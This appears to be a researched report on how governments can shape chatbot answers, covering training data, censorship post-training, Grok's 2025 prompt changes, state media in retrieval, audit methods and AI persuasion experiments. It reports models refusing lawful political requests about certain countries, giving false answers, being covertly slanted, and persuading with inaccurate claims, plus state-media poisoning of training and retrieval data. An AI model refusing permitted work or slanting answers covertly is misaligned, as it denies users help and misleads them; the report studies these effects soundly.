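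The fourth study tested whether commercial models are more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, as they should be if Chinese training text mainly affects answers in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both shown in the same language to hide which had been written in Chinese. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. AI judges then repeated the comparison on more models, with results ranging from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

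In the fifth study, the pattern held for questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. About half of the political requests in the ChatGPT sample were for school essays and work documents, so any slant in those answers could reach people who don't use chatbots.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Four GPT and Claude models answered about 134 political questions per country, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the answer in English.

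This last result is a correlation. Turkmenistan differs from Norway in wealth, in how much web text exists in its language and in what foreigners write about it in English, and any of these might widen the gap between the two answers. The researchers tested some rival explanations. The pattern generally survived when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the point of comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is unlikely that some languages produce more polite answers about every government. But they could not separate the effect of press control from the effects of everything that tends to accompany it, so the causal argument relies on the Chinese studies.

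### Newer models and smaller languages

Most of these tests ran between November 2023 and February 2025. The researchers concede in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, that companies have essentially retired the models in the paper. The researchers have since repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the cross-country study on models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

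Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the less press freedom a country has, the more answers in its language tend to favour its government. The correlation is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The new figures are less reliable than the published ones because the researchers changed some methods after Nature had accepted the paper. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, says that the new version leaves out questions a model refused, whereas the original judged refusals like any other answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's results leave out a third of the test, quite possibly the most sensitive third. Messing also finds much more memorisation in newer models. But *Memorization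 Evidence*, another page on the site, says that only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, which may explain some of the increase.

Comparing a model's answers across languages also misses bias that is present in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro favours Beijing in every language compared, so its Chinese and English answers differ little. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language. The Nature paper had made a similar comparison and found that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. A difference that large suggests that deliberate choices by the developer contributed, as well as differences in training text.

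Small languages may be more exposed to state influence than Chinese. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, state media account for 0.2% of Chinese pages in a large training dataset but 7% of pages in Serbian written in the Latin alphabet, almost all of them from outlets under state control. The study counts pages by web address, so the Chinese figure leaves out state media text copied onto other sites and would be higher with it. Even so, a government whose language has few other publishers can supply a large part of the training text in that language without planning to influence AI.

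State media make up well under 1% of the English pages, but the share of state media pages that come from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steep rise after 2024 came mainly from independent public broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages, which protected their journalism but also removed it from future training data. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year, including a recent reclassification of the US government's foreign broadcasters as state-controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

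Training data is a slow way for a government to get a particular answer from a model. The government has to publish the text, wait for someone to collect it, and then wait for the next model. This is nearly useless to a leader who needs control during a disputed election, but a government that has controlled its press for decades has already published such text. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government has deliberately influenced models this way in the past. They expect governments to try, if they aren't already doing so, because the incentive grows as more people rely on chatbots.

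### Post-training: how a rule becomes a refusal

A legal ban on content that threatens state authority doesn't list the prompts it covers, so a company's staff have to turn the ban into training examples. They collect questions that might lead to forbidden answers, then write or select an acceptable reply to each, which may be a refusal or an approved phrase. The company then trains the model to prefer those replies, tests it, and adds examples where it fails.

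The model learns a general pattern from these examples and applies it to questions that nobody listed. The company therefore doesn't have to foresee every wording, but the model also refuses questions the rule doesn't cover. A model trained on many examples of refusing questions about the 1989 protests in Beijing may also refuse a question about student protests somewhere else.

A company could correct this with more examples of harmless questions that deserve an answer. It has little reason to do so if the law punishes forbidden answers and ignores needless refusals. Suppose the company thinks an answer has a probability *p* of breaking the rule. A forbidden answer would cost it *L* in fines or a lost licence, and a needless refusal would cost it *c* in annoyed users. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

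*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a forbidden answer harms a company 99 times as much as a needless refusal, the company should refuse whenever the risk of a forbidden answer is above 1%. At that threshold, it refuses 99 harmless questions for every forbidden answer it prevents. A vague rule makes this worse by raising the risk for every question near the subject. China's standard discourages needless refusals by capping how often a model can refuse a list of questions it ought to answer, but the developer compiles the list and can meet the cap while refusing many other questions. The same arithmetic applies in a democracy that sets large fines for vaguely defined harms.

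Post-training can also change the content of the answers a model does give. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Chinese models now promote subtly pro-Beijing views as well as avoiding forbidden subjects. The China Media Project, a research group, got Alibaba's Qwen3 to set out its internal rules. The model's account is a useful lead but weak evidence, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Tests of their answers are better evidence. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that five leading Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-China claims 60% of the time. That test used only ten claims, all already known to be false, so it measures how the models handle propaganda, not how they answer everyday questions.

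Post-training does not necessarily remove what a model learned earlier. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared three families of open models with their training text. Across eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the positions in the text correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88 out of a maximum of 1). Most models already expressed these positions before post-training and still did afterwards. However, the models were small and the text was mostly English, and a developer trying to change a particular view might well succeed.

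The same study found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. In the American argument about neutrality, an official who complains that a model leans left may therefore be right about its answers but wrong to assume that someone at the company decided on them.

Whoever downloads a model gets the effects of both its training text and its post-training. Chinese models are spreading abroad partly because they are cheap and capable, so Chinese content rules can affect a user in Nairobi or Berlin whose own government never adopted them. But a downloaded copy is easier to correct than a service that runs in China, because it doesn't include any filter that the Chinese operator applies to finished answers, and its new owner can retrain it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1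 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Most businesses that build on a cheap model have no reason to retrain it in this way.

### System prompts: the changes to Grok

The best-documented system prompt changes are the ones xAI made to Grok in 2025. No government is known to have asked for them, but they show how quickly an operator can make such changes.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company withdrew it. Early on 14 May, someone altered the instructions for Grok's account on X. Within hours it was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI again called the change unauthorised, and Waight and colleagues cite its admission that the change had steered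 Grok towards a particular political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts. In July it added the instruction to be less wary of "politically incorrect" claims, and removed it within days, after the posts praising Hitler.

If xAI's account of the first two episodes is true, one employee could change the political answers of a chatbot with millions of users, and colleagues found out afterwards, when the public did. If not, the company made the changes deliberately. In either case, a government with the cooperation of a few people at an operator could change a chatbot's answers within a day, without training a new model or publishing a rule.

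All three changes were discovered because they were crude or because users obtained the prompt. A subtler instruction, such as to call an emergency decree "disputed" instead of "unlawful", would affect only people who asked about the decree and might never be noticed. The Grok cases are therefore strong evidence of how quickly an operator can change a model's answers, but weak evidence of how often operators do so. Publishing the prompt helps expose such changes only if the published text is the one in use.

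A system prompt affects only the product that uses it. A business that builds its own service on Grok writes its own instructions, and so does anyone who runs a downloaded model. A government that wants to control answers through system prompts therefore has to control every large operator separately, for as long as it wants the effect to last.

### Retrieval: which sources models cite

A model that searches the web can pick up material a government published the same day. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, measured how often such material turns up. In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan. State-aligned sources appeared in 57% of the responses.

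FDD calls an outlet "state-aligned" if it repeats a government's line and lacks editorial independence. State money alone does not qualify, so the BBC is not on the list. FDD's regional experts classified each outlet by hand. They included Al Jazeera because Qatar's government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar has no free press. This decision matters a great deal because, by FDD's count, the models directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* supports the label, since it draws on a separate database that also treats Al Jazeera as state-controlled. FDD's description of the results as propaganda that serves America's adversaries is harder to accept. It fits Russian and Chinese outlets, but Qatar and Turkey both host American forces.

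The design also pushed the figure up. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources", and about two thirds of the questions were deliberately loaded. Citing China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, may be reasonable in an answer about Beijing's reaction to an arms sale. FDD itself observes that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to. The 57% therefore measures how often people who ask for sources about these conflicts receive a link to a state-aligned outlet, not the share of answers that were slanted.

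*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested four models on 720 questions about which country disputed territories belong to, after having them read state media articles. The articles made the answers agree with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 settings and more often in only 2. English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreigners, increased the differences between answers in different languages the most. So retrieved propaganda can change what a model writes. However, the models were old (the strongest was GPT-4o), and they received only state media, while a real search would usually return other sources too.

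State media have an advantage in retrieval because they want everyone to read them for free. In a study cited by FDD, the public relations software firm BuzzStream reported that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their articles to answer questions. Search results also depend on the language of the question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims more often in Mandarin than in English, and attributed this partly to the sources available in each language.

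### Does Russia plant material for models to find?

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is an operation that French authorities identified in 2024. Its websites republish stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. They publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers, which led several researchers to suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. It attributed this to a deliberate campaign to feed propaganda to AI models.

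A few months later Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Most of the references came in response to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The researchers attribute them to a "data void", in which the model cites Pravda because almost nothing else is available.

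The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different kinds of prompts. NewsGuard started from false claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. This method is useful for finding weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. The Harvard study is a better guide to ordinary use, although it covered only a few questions and a few chatbots. Neither study could determine why a search tool had picked a particular page. What the network was meant to achieve is also a separate question from whether it succeeded.

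A model may face a data void where a human reader would not. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, Claude cited Pravda, although the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question contained no Pravda pages. Many newspapers cover the war's casualties, but paywalls and blocks may keep a model from reading them. If that is why Claude cited Pravda, agreements that let AI companies use reliable journalism would do more good than a blocklist of Russian sites, which the Pravda network can evade by registering new addresses.

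The void explanation fits the present evidence better than the claim that Russia has broadly corrupted the models. But some voids are predictable, and a government can prepare for them. In the first hours after a disputed vote count or an emergency decree, especially in a language with few speakers, there may be very little for a model to retrieve except what the government has just published.

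## Testing whether a model favours a government

An audit tests a model by giving it controlled requests and comparing the answers. It can show that a model favours a government, but it seldom shows why.

### How to run an audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot shields the Thai monarchy from criticism.

1. She states the suspicion in a form that could turn out false, such as "the model refuses to criticise the King of Thailand more often than the British king". "The model is biased" is too vague, because some odd answer will always turn up to support it.
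2. She writes matched requests that differ in one feature, which may be the country, the language or the leader. If she changed the country and the language together, she couldn't tell which had mattered. Language alone can shift the answers, as Waight and colleagues found when they put the same questions about China in Chinese and in English.
3. She fixes the model version and the access route. A chat site adds a system prompt and filters that may be missing from the API, the interface through which other software uses the model.
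4. She sends each request several times, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.
5. Coders sort the answers by a written rule, without knowing which version of the request produced each one. A flyer attacking a king names him, so someone has to black out names and places first.
6. She tests whether chance could easily have produced the difference.
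7. She publishes the prompts so that others can repeat the test, as Pan and Xu did in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). A company can train a model to pass questions it has seen, so it makes sense to hold a few back.

### The Oversight Board's audit

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two were for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion: whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The last two were for an argument justifying violence and a violent limerick.

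The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the requests named four targets: an office, a person, an institution and the government as a whole. With five repetitions, this should have produced 14,000 answers, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524.

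Reviewers labelled 1,090 answers by hand, and the Board used these to build automatic classifiers for the rest. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal. To check the classifiers, pairs of reviewers labelled another 390 answers without seeing each other's labels or the classifiers'. The classifiers matched the human verdict 97% of the time. The Board does not describe hiding the country from the reviewers, so the coding was only partly blind.

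The gap mentioned earlier, 14% refusals for permissive places against 34% for restrictive ones, comes from the flyers and limericks. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the figure for China was 45%. From the raw percentages, the odds of refusal are about 3.2 times as high for restrictive places. In the Board's statistical analysis, which allows for differences between models, places and targets, the ratio is 8.6. It is larger because the raw figures combine models that refuse almost nothing with models that refuse a great deal, which hides some of the difference within each model. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1, because the thousands of answers cover only five places of each kind.

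Taiwan does not fit the pattern. It is a democracy that permits harsh criticism of its leaders, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive ones. If models simply reproduced local speech laws, Taiwan's refusal rate should have been close to Japan's. Some models may be avoiding subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, or any contested subject.

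Models declined 41% of the opinion requests for permissive and restrictive places alike, and they refused nearly all the requests about violence (94% for permissive places, 92% for restrictive ones). When they did give an opinion, the odds that they advised supporting the authorities were about an eighth as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones, but the odds that they said there was no good reason to protest were 5.5 times as high.

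These two findings are consistent if the models were warning people of danger. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. A model that disapproves of a government but advises against protest isn't favouring that government, although the government benefits if people follow the advice. DeepSeek's models come closer to favouritism. DeepSeek-V3 took China's side in all 60 of its opinions about the country. DeepSeek-R1 took China's side in 84% of its opinions on China but Turkey's side in only 2% of its opinions on Turkey, so it was not lenient towards repressive governments in general.

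The Board acknowledges that the study used a small number of prompts, all in English, and reached the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters switched off, so the results describe the underlying models and not the chat apps built on them. The opinion results come mostly from models that seldom refuse. The report's figures for Gemini 3 Flash are inconsistent, with no refusals of critical material in the text but 25% on Taiwan in a table, so the combined figures are safer to rely on than those for single models. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the ten models, but the Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

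### How many answers an audit needs

Small audits miss real differences. To compare two refusal rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, an auditor needs roughly this many independent answers in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists (the "power" of the test). For rates of 14% and 34%, this is

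7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.2244) / 0.04 ≈ 68.

Smaller differences need far more answers. Detecting 14% against 24% takes about 238 per group, because halving the gap quadruples the last term.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. An auditor who sends one request 68 times learns a lot about that request and almost nothing about how the model treats a country. If each prompt runs *m* times, and *r* measures how alike the answers to one prompt are (0 for no more alike than any others, 1 for identical), then *N* answers are worth only about

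*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

The Board gave each of its ten models 40 different requests for flyers and limericks per group and ran each request five times, producing 200 answers per group. If a model nearly always treats a given request the same way (*r* = 0.8), those 200 answers carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, which is too few to reliably detect a 20-point gap in a single model. Pooling the models helps, but the gain is limited because all ten answered the same 40 requests about the same five places. An auditor who can collect more answers will usually learn more from new requests and new countries than from more repetitions.

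### Changing one thing at a time

Saudi Arabia and Chile differ in much more than their speech laws, so the Board could not tell which difference the models were reacting to. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) got closer by varying three features separately within the same request.

The first version of a request might concern a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan, the second the same policy in Lyon and Marseille, and the third the same policy in two invented towns. Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, strike or boycott, and the other half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Half of all the requests supported the government and half opposed it. Everything requested was lawful and peaceful. The 18 topics produced 216 political requests, and the researchers added 12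 about harmless community activities such as a charity book drive.

| Models | Refused when about China | Refused when about a foreign democracy | Refused when about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American companies | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing the place names to Chinese ones raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. The rates for foreign and invented places were similar, so the models were reacting to China rather than to place names in general. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a full plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels.

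The Chinese models' refusal rate also rose by 27 percentage points when a request asked for help organising others, and by 15 points when it opposed the government instead of supporting it. Even among requests that supported the government, the models refused 24% of those for solitary work and 54% of those for organising. For non-political community activities, switching from solitary work to organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

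This resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than the censors, and also refused 42% of the requests to criticise the government that involved no organising. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled them as not organising anyone 95% of the time, so inability to tell the difference does not explain the refusals. Companies may fear forbidden answers more than needless refusals, or safety training on other subjects may have affected these responses too.

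### Why refusal rates mislead

The comparison between Chinese and American models attracts the most attention, but it was the weakest part of the study. Liu and colleagues matched 58 requests for help with acts such as rigging elections or censoring the press with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political requests. But with four models on each side, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American", and about a quarter of them produced a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared. Most people would also want a model to refuse to help rig an election, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of whose interests the model serves.

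The language of the requests also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same (29 points), but the gap between requests about China and about foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more often, hedging heavily or recommending official channels without openly refusing. They did so in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap, though not to its English size. An audit that counts only open refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. Liu and colleagues also found that how often a model refuses does not predict how firmly its refusals hold.

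A model can withhold information by giving a false answer as well as by refusing to answer. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist.

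Completely inaccurate answers made up 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' output and 6% to 10% of the other models', so the two ranges overlap. Models also give false answers about uncensored subjects, so a single false answer is poor evidence of censorship. The refusals are stronger evidence because Pan and Xu used 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can read about freely, as a control. The difference in refusal rates between the two groups was much smaller on these topics. If the Chinese models were simply worse or more prone to refusing, that difference should have persisted.

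The study is less informative about current models because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

### Where audits go wrong

**There is no agreed neutral baseline.** An audit can show that a model treats two governments differently, but not which treatment is right. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for flyers, since a model can write one against any leader without taking a position, but it is a bad standard for opinions, because a model that praised every government equally would be flattering the worst of them. Comparing a model with its rivals doesn't provide a baseline either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that the models' judgments differed by region, by language and even among American models.

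Calvert contrasts the differences the Board measured with the FTC's proposal on ideological distortion, whose examples are mostly hypothetical. He is right that the Board has better data. But the Board mainly tests whether a model will do a task, so it avoids the hardest part of the FTC's problem, which is judging whether an answer is true. American agencies that test models for neutrality under the purchasing memo M-26-04 will have to make that judgment. Auditors can test most reliably with tasks that a model can do for any side, and with facts that anyone can check, such as the date of an election.

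Most large audits use AI to sort the answers, and the AI judge can have errors and biases of its own. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. If a classifier like that erred equally often in both directions, true refusal rates of 14% and 34% would appear as about 20% and 37%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. Errors that depend on the country are worse than errors that only shrink the gap. If the judge accepts a vague answer about China as a complete one, for instance, the audit may report a false difference or miss a real one.

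Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that their ratings are correct, since they may have learned the same habits from similar text. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers whose agreement scored 0.93, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Human coders also checked 480 answers, and the score of 0.94 from that check is more reassuring. Human coders are still working through the full set.

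A company can change a model without changing its name. If refusals about one government double between spring and autumn, the cause could be official pressure, a new round of post-training or a bug fix. Some of the Board's ten models had dated version names, but others were previews with no date. If auditors rerun a fixed set of requests every week, including some non-political ones, they can tell roughly when a change happened and whether it affected only political requests.

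Tests through the API miss two restrictions that users can face. In manual tests of Chinese services, Pan and Xu saw whole conversations disappear and found that repeated sensitive questions could get an account suspended.

**Caution can be mistaken for censorship.** Some models avoid all kinds of controversy. The Future of Free Speech (2025) gave eight models 64 lawful but contentious prompts each, on subjects such as reproductive rights and the legacy of colonialism. Seven of the eight answered at least 73% of them, and the models from xAI, Google and Meta answered more than 90%. Alibaba's was the most restrictive. Nearly all were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post. The prompts didn't compare governments, so the results aren't evidence that a model favours one, but they indicate how much ordinary caution an auditor should expect.

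A model that is more cautious about some countries for a good reason is harder to judge. Organising a rally in Beijing is more dangerous than organising one in Lyon, even if the rally supports the government, so a model that refused only to protect users would also refuse more often for Beijing. This could account for many of the American models' refusals about China. It explains the Chinese models' refusals poorly. Half the requests about China involved no organising, and the Chinese models refused 86% of all the requests about China. Even if they refused every request to organise, they must also have refused at least 72% of the requests for solitary research or writing. Auditors could test the safety explanation by having the user mention living abroad.

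Censored training text, over-cautious post-training and a government order can all produce the same refusal, so the Board could not identify the cause from the outputs. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

Release dates can help narrow the causes. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might explain the difference just as well. Pan and Xu therefore do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

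### What companies could disclose

A public record of government requests would help most in linking a change in a model's answers to its cause. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about official demands to remove posts. The Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to after release. The Future of Free Speech found that the eight companies it examined disclosed limited information about state requests to remove content or suspend accounts, with Google doing best.

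To be useful to auditors, an entry recording a government request would have to give the government body, the date, the stage of development, what the officials wanted and what the company did. Auditors could then run the same prompts on the versions before and after that date, using prompts about other countries as a control. If only the answers about the requesting government changed, just after the request, that would be far stronger evidence of state influence than any comparison of finished models can provide. This would require companies to keep older versions available to researchers and publish a dated list of changes.

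The record should also include informal requests. The Board has long pressed Meta to count demands that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's own rules. This matters because an official can get something removed without a legal order by asking a company to enforce its own policy. The same approach would work on a chatbot if the official asked for better enforcement of a "safety" policy.

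Users need a notice at the moment an answer is affected. The Board recommends that a model tell the user when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped or blocked an answer, and name the country concerned. There is a precedent in social media. In 2024, Meta began telling users when a government request had led to the removal of their posts. An accurate notice would also replace the invented reasons models now give.

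Companies could also disclose more about training. None of the eight that The Future of Free Speech studied had given a meaningful account of its training data. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and full details of how a model learned to refuse could help people bypass its safeguards. A list of main sources and a summary of the instructions to raters would carry less risk and still let auditors check some of the rival explanations.

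Records of government requests would miss rules that apply to every provider. A company that follows China's content standard may never receive an individual demand about Tiananmen Square, so it would also have to state which national standards it trained the model to meet and whether it sells the same version abroad.

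## Estimating the effect on citizens and elections

A model that shields a government from criticism does little harm if hardly anyone asks it about politics, or if the people who ask ignore the answer. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people ask. Experiments measure how much an answer can sway people, but usually only minutes later and in a paid survey, under conditions very different from those in which people vote.

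### How many voters ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, but few consult them about elections. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October for *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), and 8% said they were using a chatbot to find out about that autumn's elections. Of those, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote. Such use was more common among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%).

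Figures from other polls differ, partly because the questions differed. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, from the newsletter anchorchange, reports that 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, though some of them probably never did.

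Slightly more people use chatbots for news. In the United States, the figure is about 10% according to ISD and 13% according to a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026). Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly global survey of news audiences, puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

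Nearly all of these people have other sources. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports from the same survey that 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news sites and apps. Chatbots also reach 18% of the heaviest news consumers, but only 7% of people who look at the news once a day. A typical person who gets a slanted answer today will therefore hear about the same subject somewhere else, though she may not notice the conflict. Fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news say they often or always click through to the original story.

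These figures leave out the AI summaries on search pages. ISD reports that 60% of Americans read them, so many people read a model's answers without having chosen to consult one. However, Google switches its summaries off for some searches about breaking news and shows links to news stories instead, according to the Reuters Institute. If Google kept to that policy in the hours after a disputed vote, exposure would fall just when controlling the answers would be most valuable.

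### What the persuasion experiments found

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model by text, and rate it again. The researchers compare these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The largest set of experiments is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), and drew 76,977 responses from British adults. The researchers told 19 models to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants' opinions were 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of the control group. The researchers estimate that a model using every technique that worked would have moved opinions 15.9 points. Among some participants surveyed again a month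 later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The techniques that worked best are ones an AI company can apply through post-training or a prompt. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so keeping files on citizens would do little to make a government's chatbots more persuasive. The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

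Opinions about presidential candidates in the United States moved less. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study in Nature, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained after a month. For comparison, they estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

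Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. Roughly one respondent in ten switched when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day, one of the researchers told the news agency AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025). However, this figure reflects only what people said in a survey straight after the conversation. Participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and had agreed to listen.

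*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models moved opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their advantage over the best-coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This result raises the most concern about state control because it suggests that a model using false material would be almost as persuasive.

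Most of the effect wore off, however. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment on whether people would give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the model raised much more than canvassers did. Four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect of either on a new donation.

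Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The answer affects how much weight to give search summaries, which involve no conversation. Summaries also reach people who would never have a nine-minute debate with a chatbot, and even on the first study's figures, a written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

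### Hidden slant and omission

All these experiments tested open persuasion by a model. A government that controls a model's answers would more often want to covertly slant replies to neutral questions or leave out damaging information.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's hidden political slant affected about 300 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants talked freely with a model while forming opinions on little-known policies and dividing up a city budget. Some were given a model set up to lean left or right, and they moved towards its side even when they belonged to the other party. Few people have firm views on these topics, so the effect would probably be smaller for a well-known president and larger for a judge or a local council candidate.

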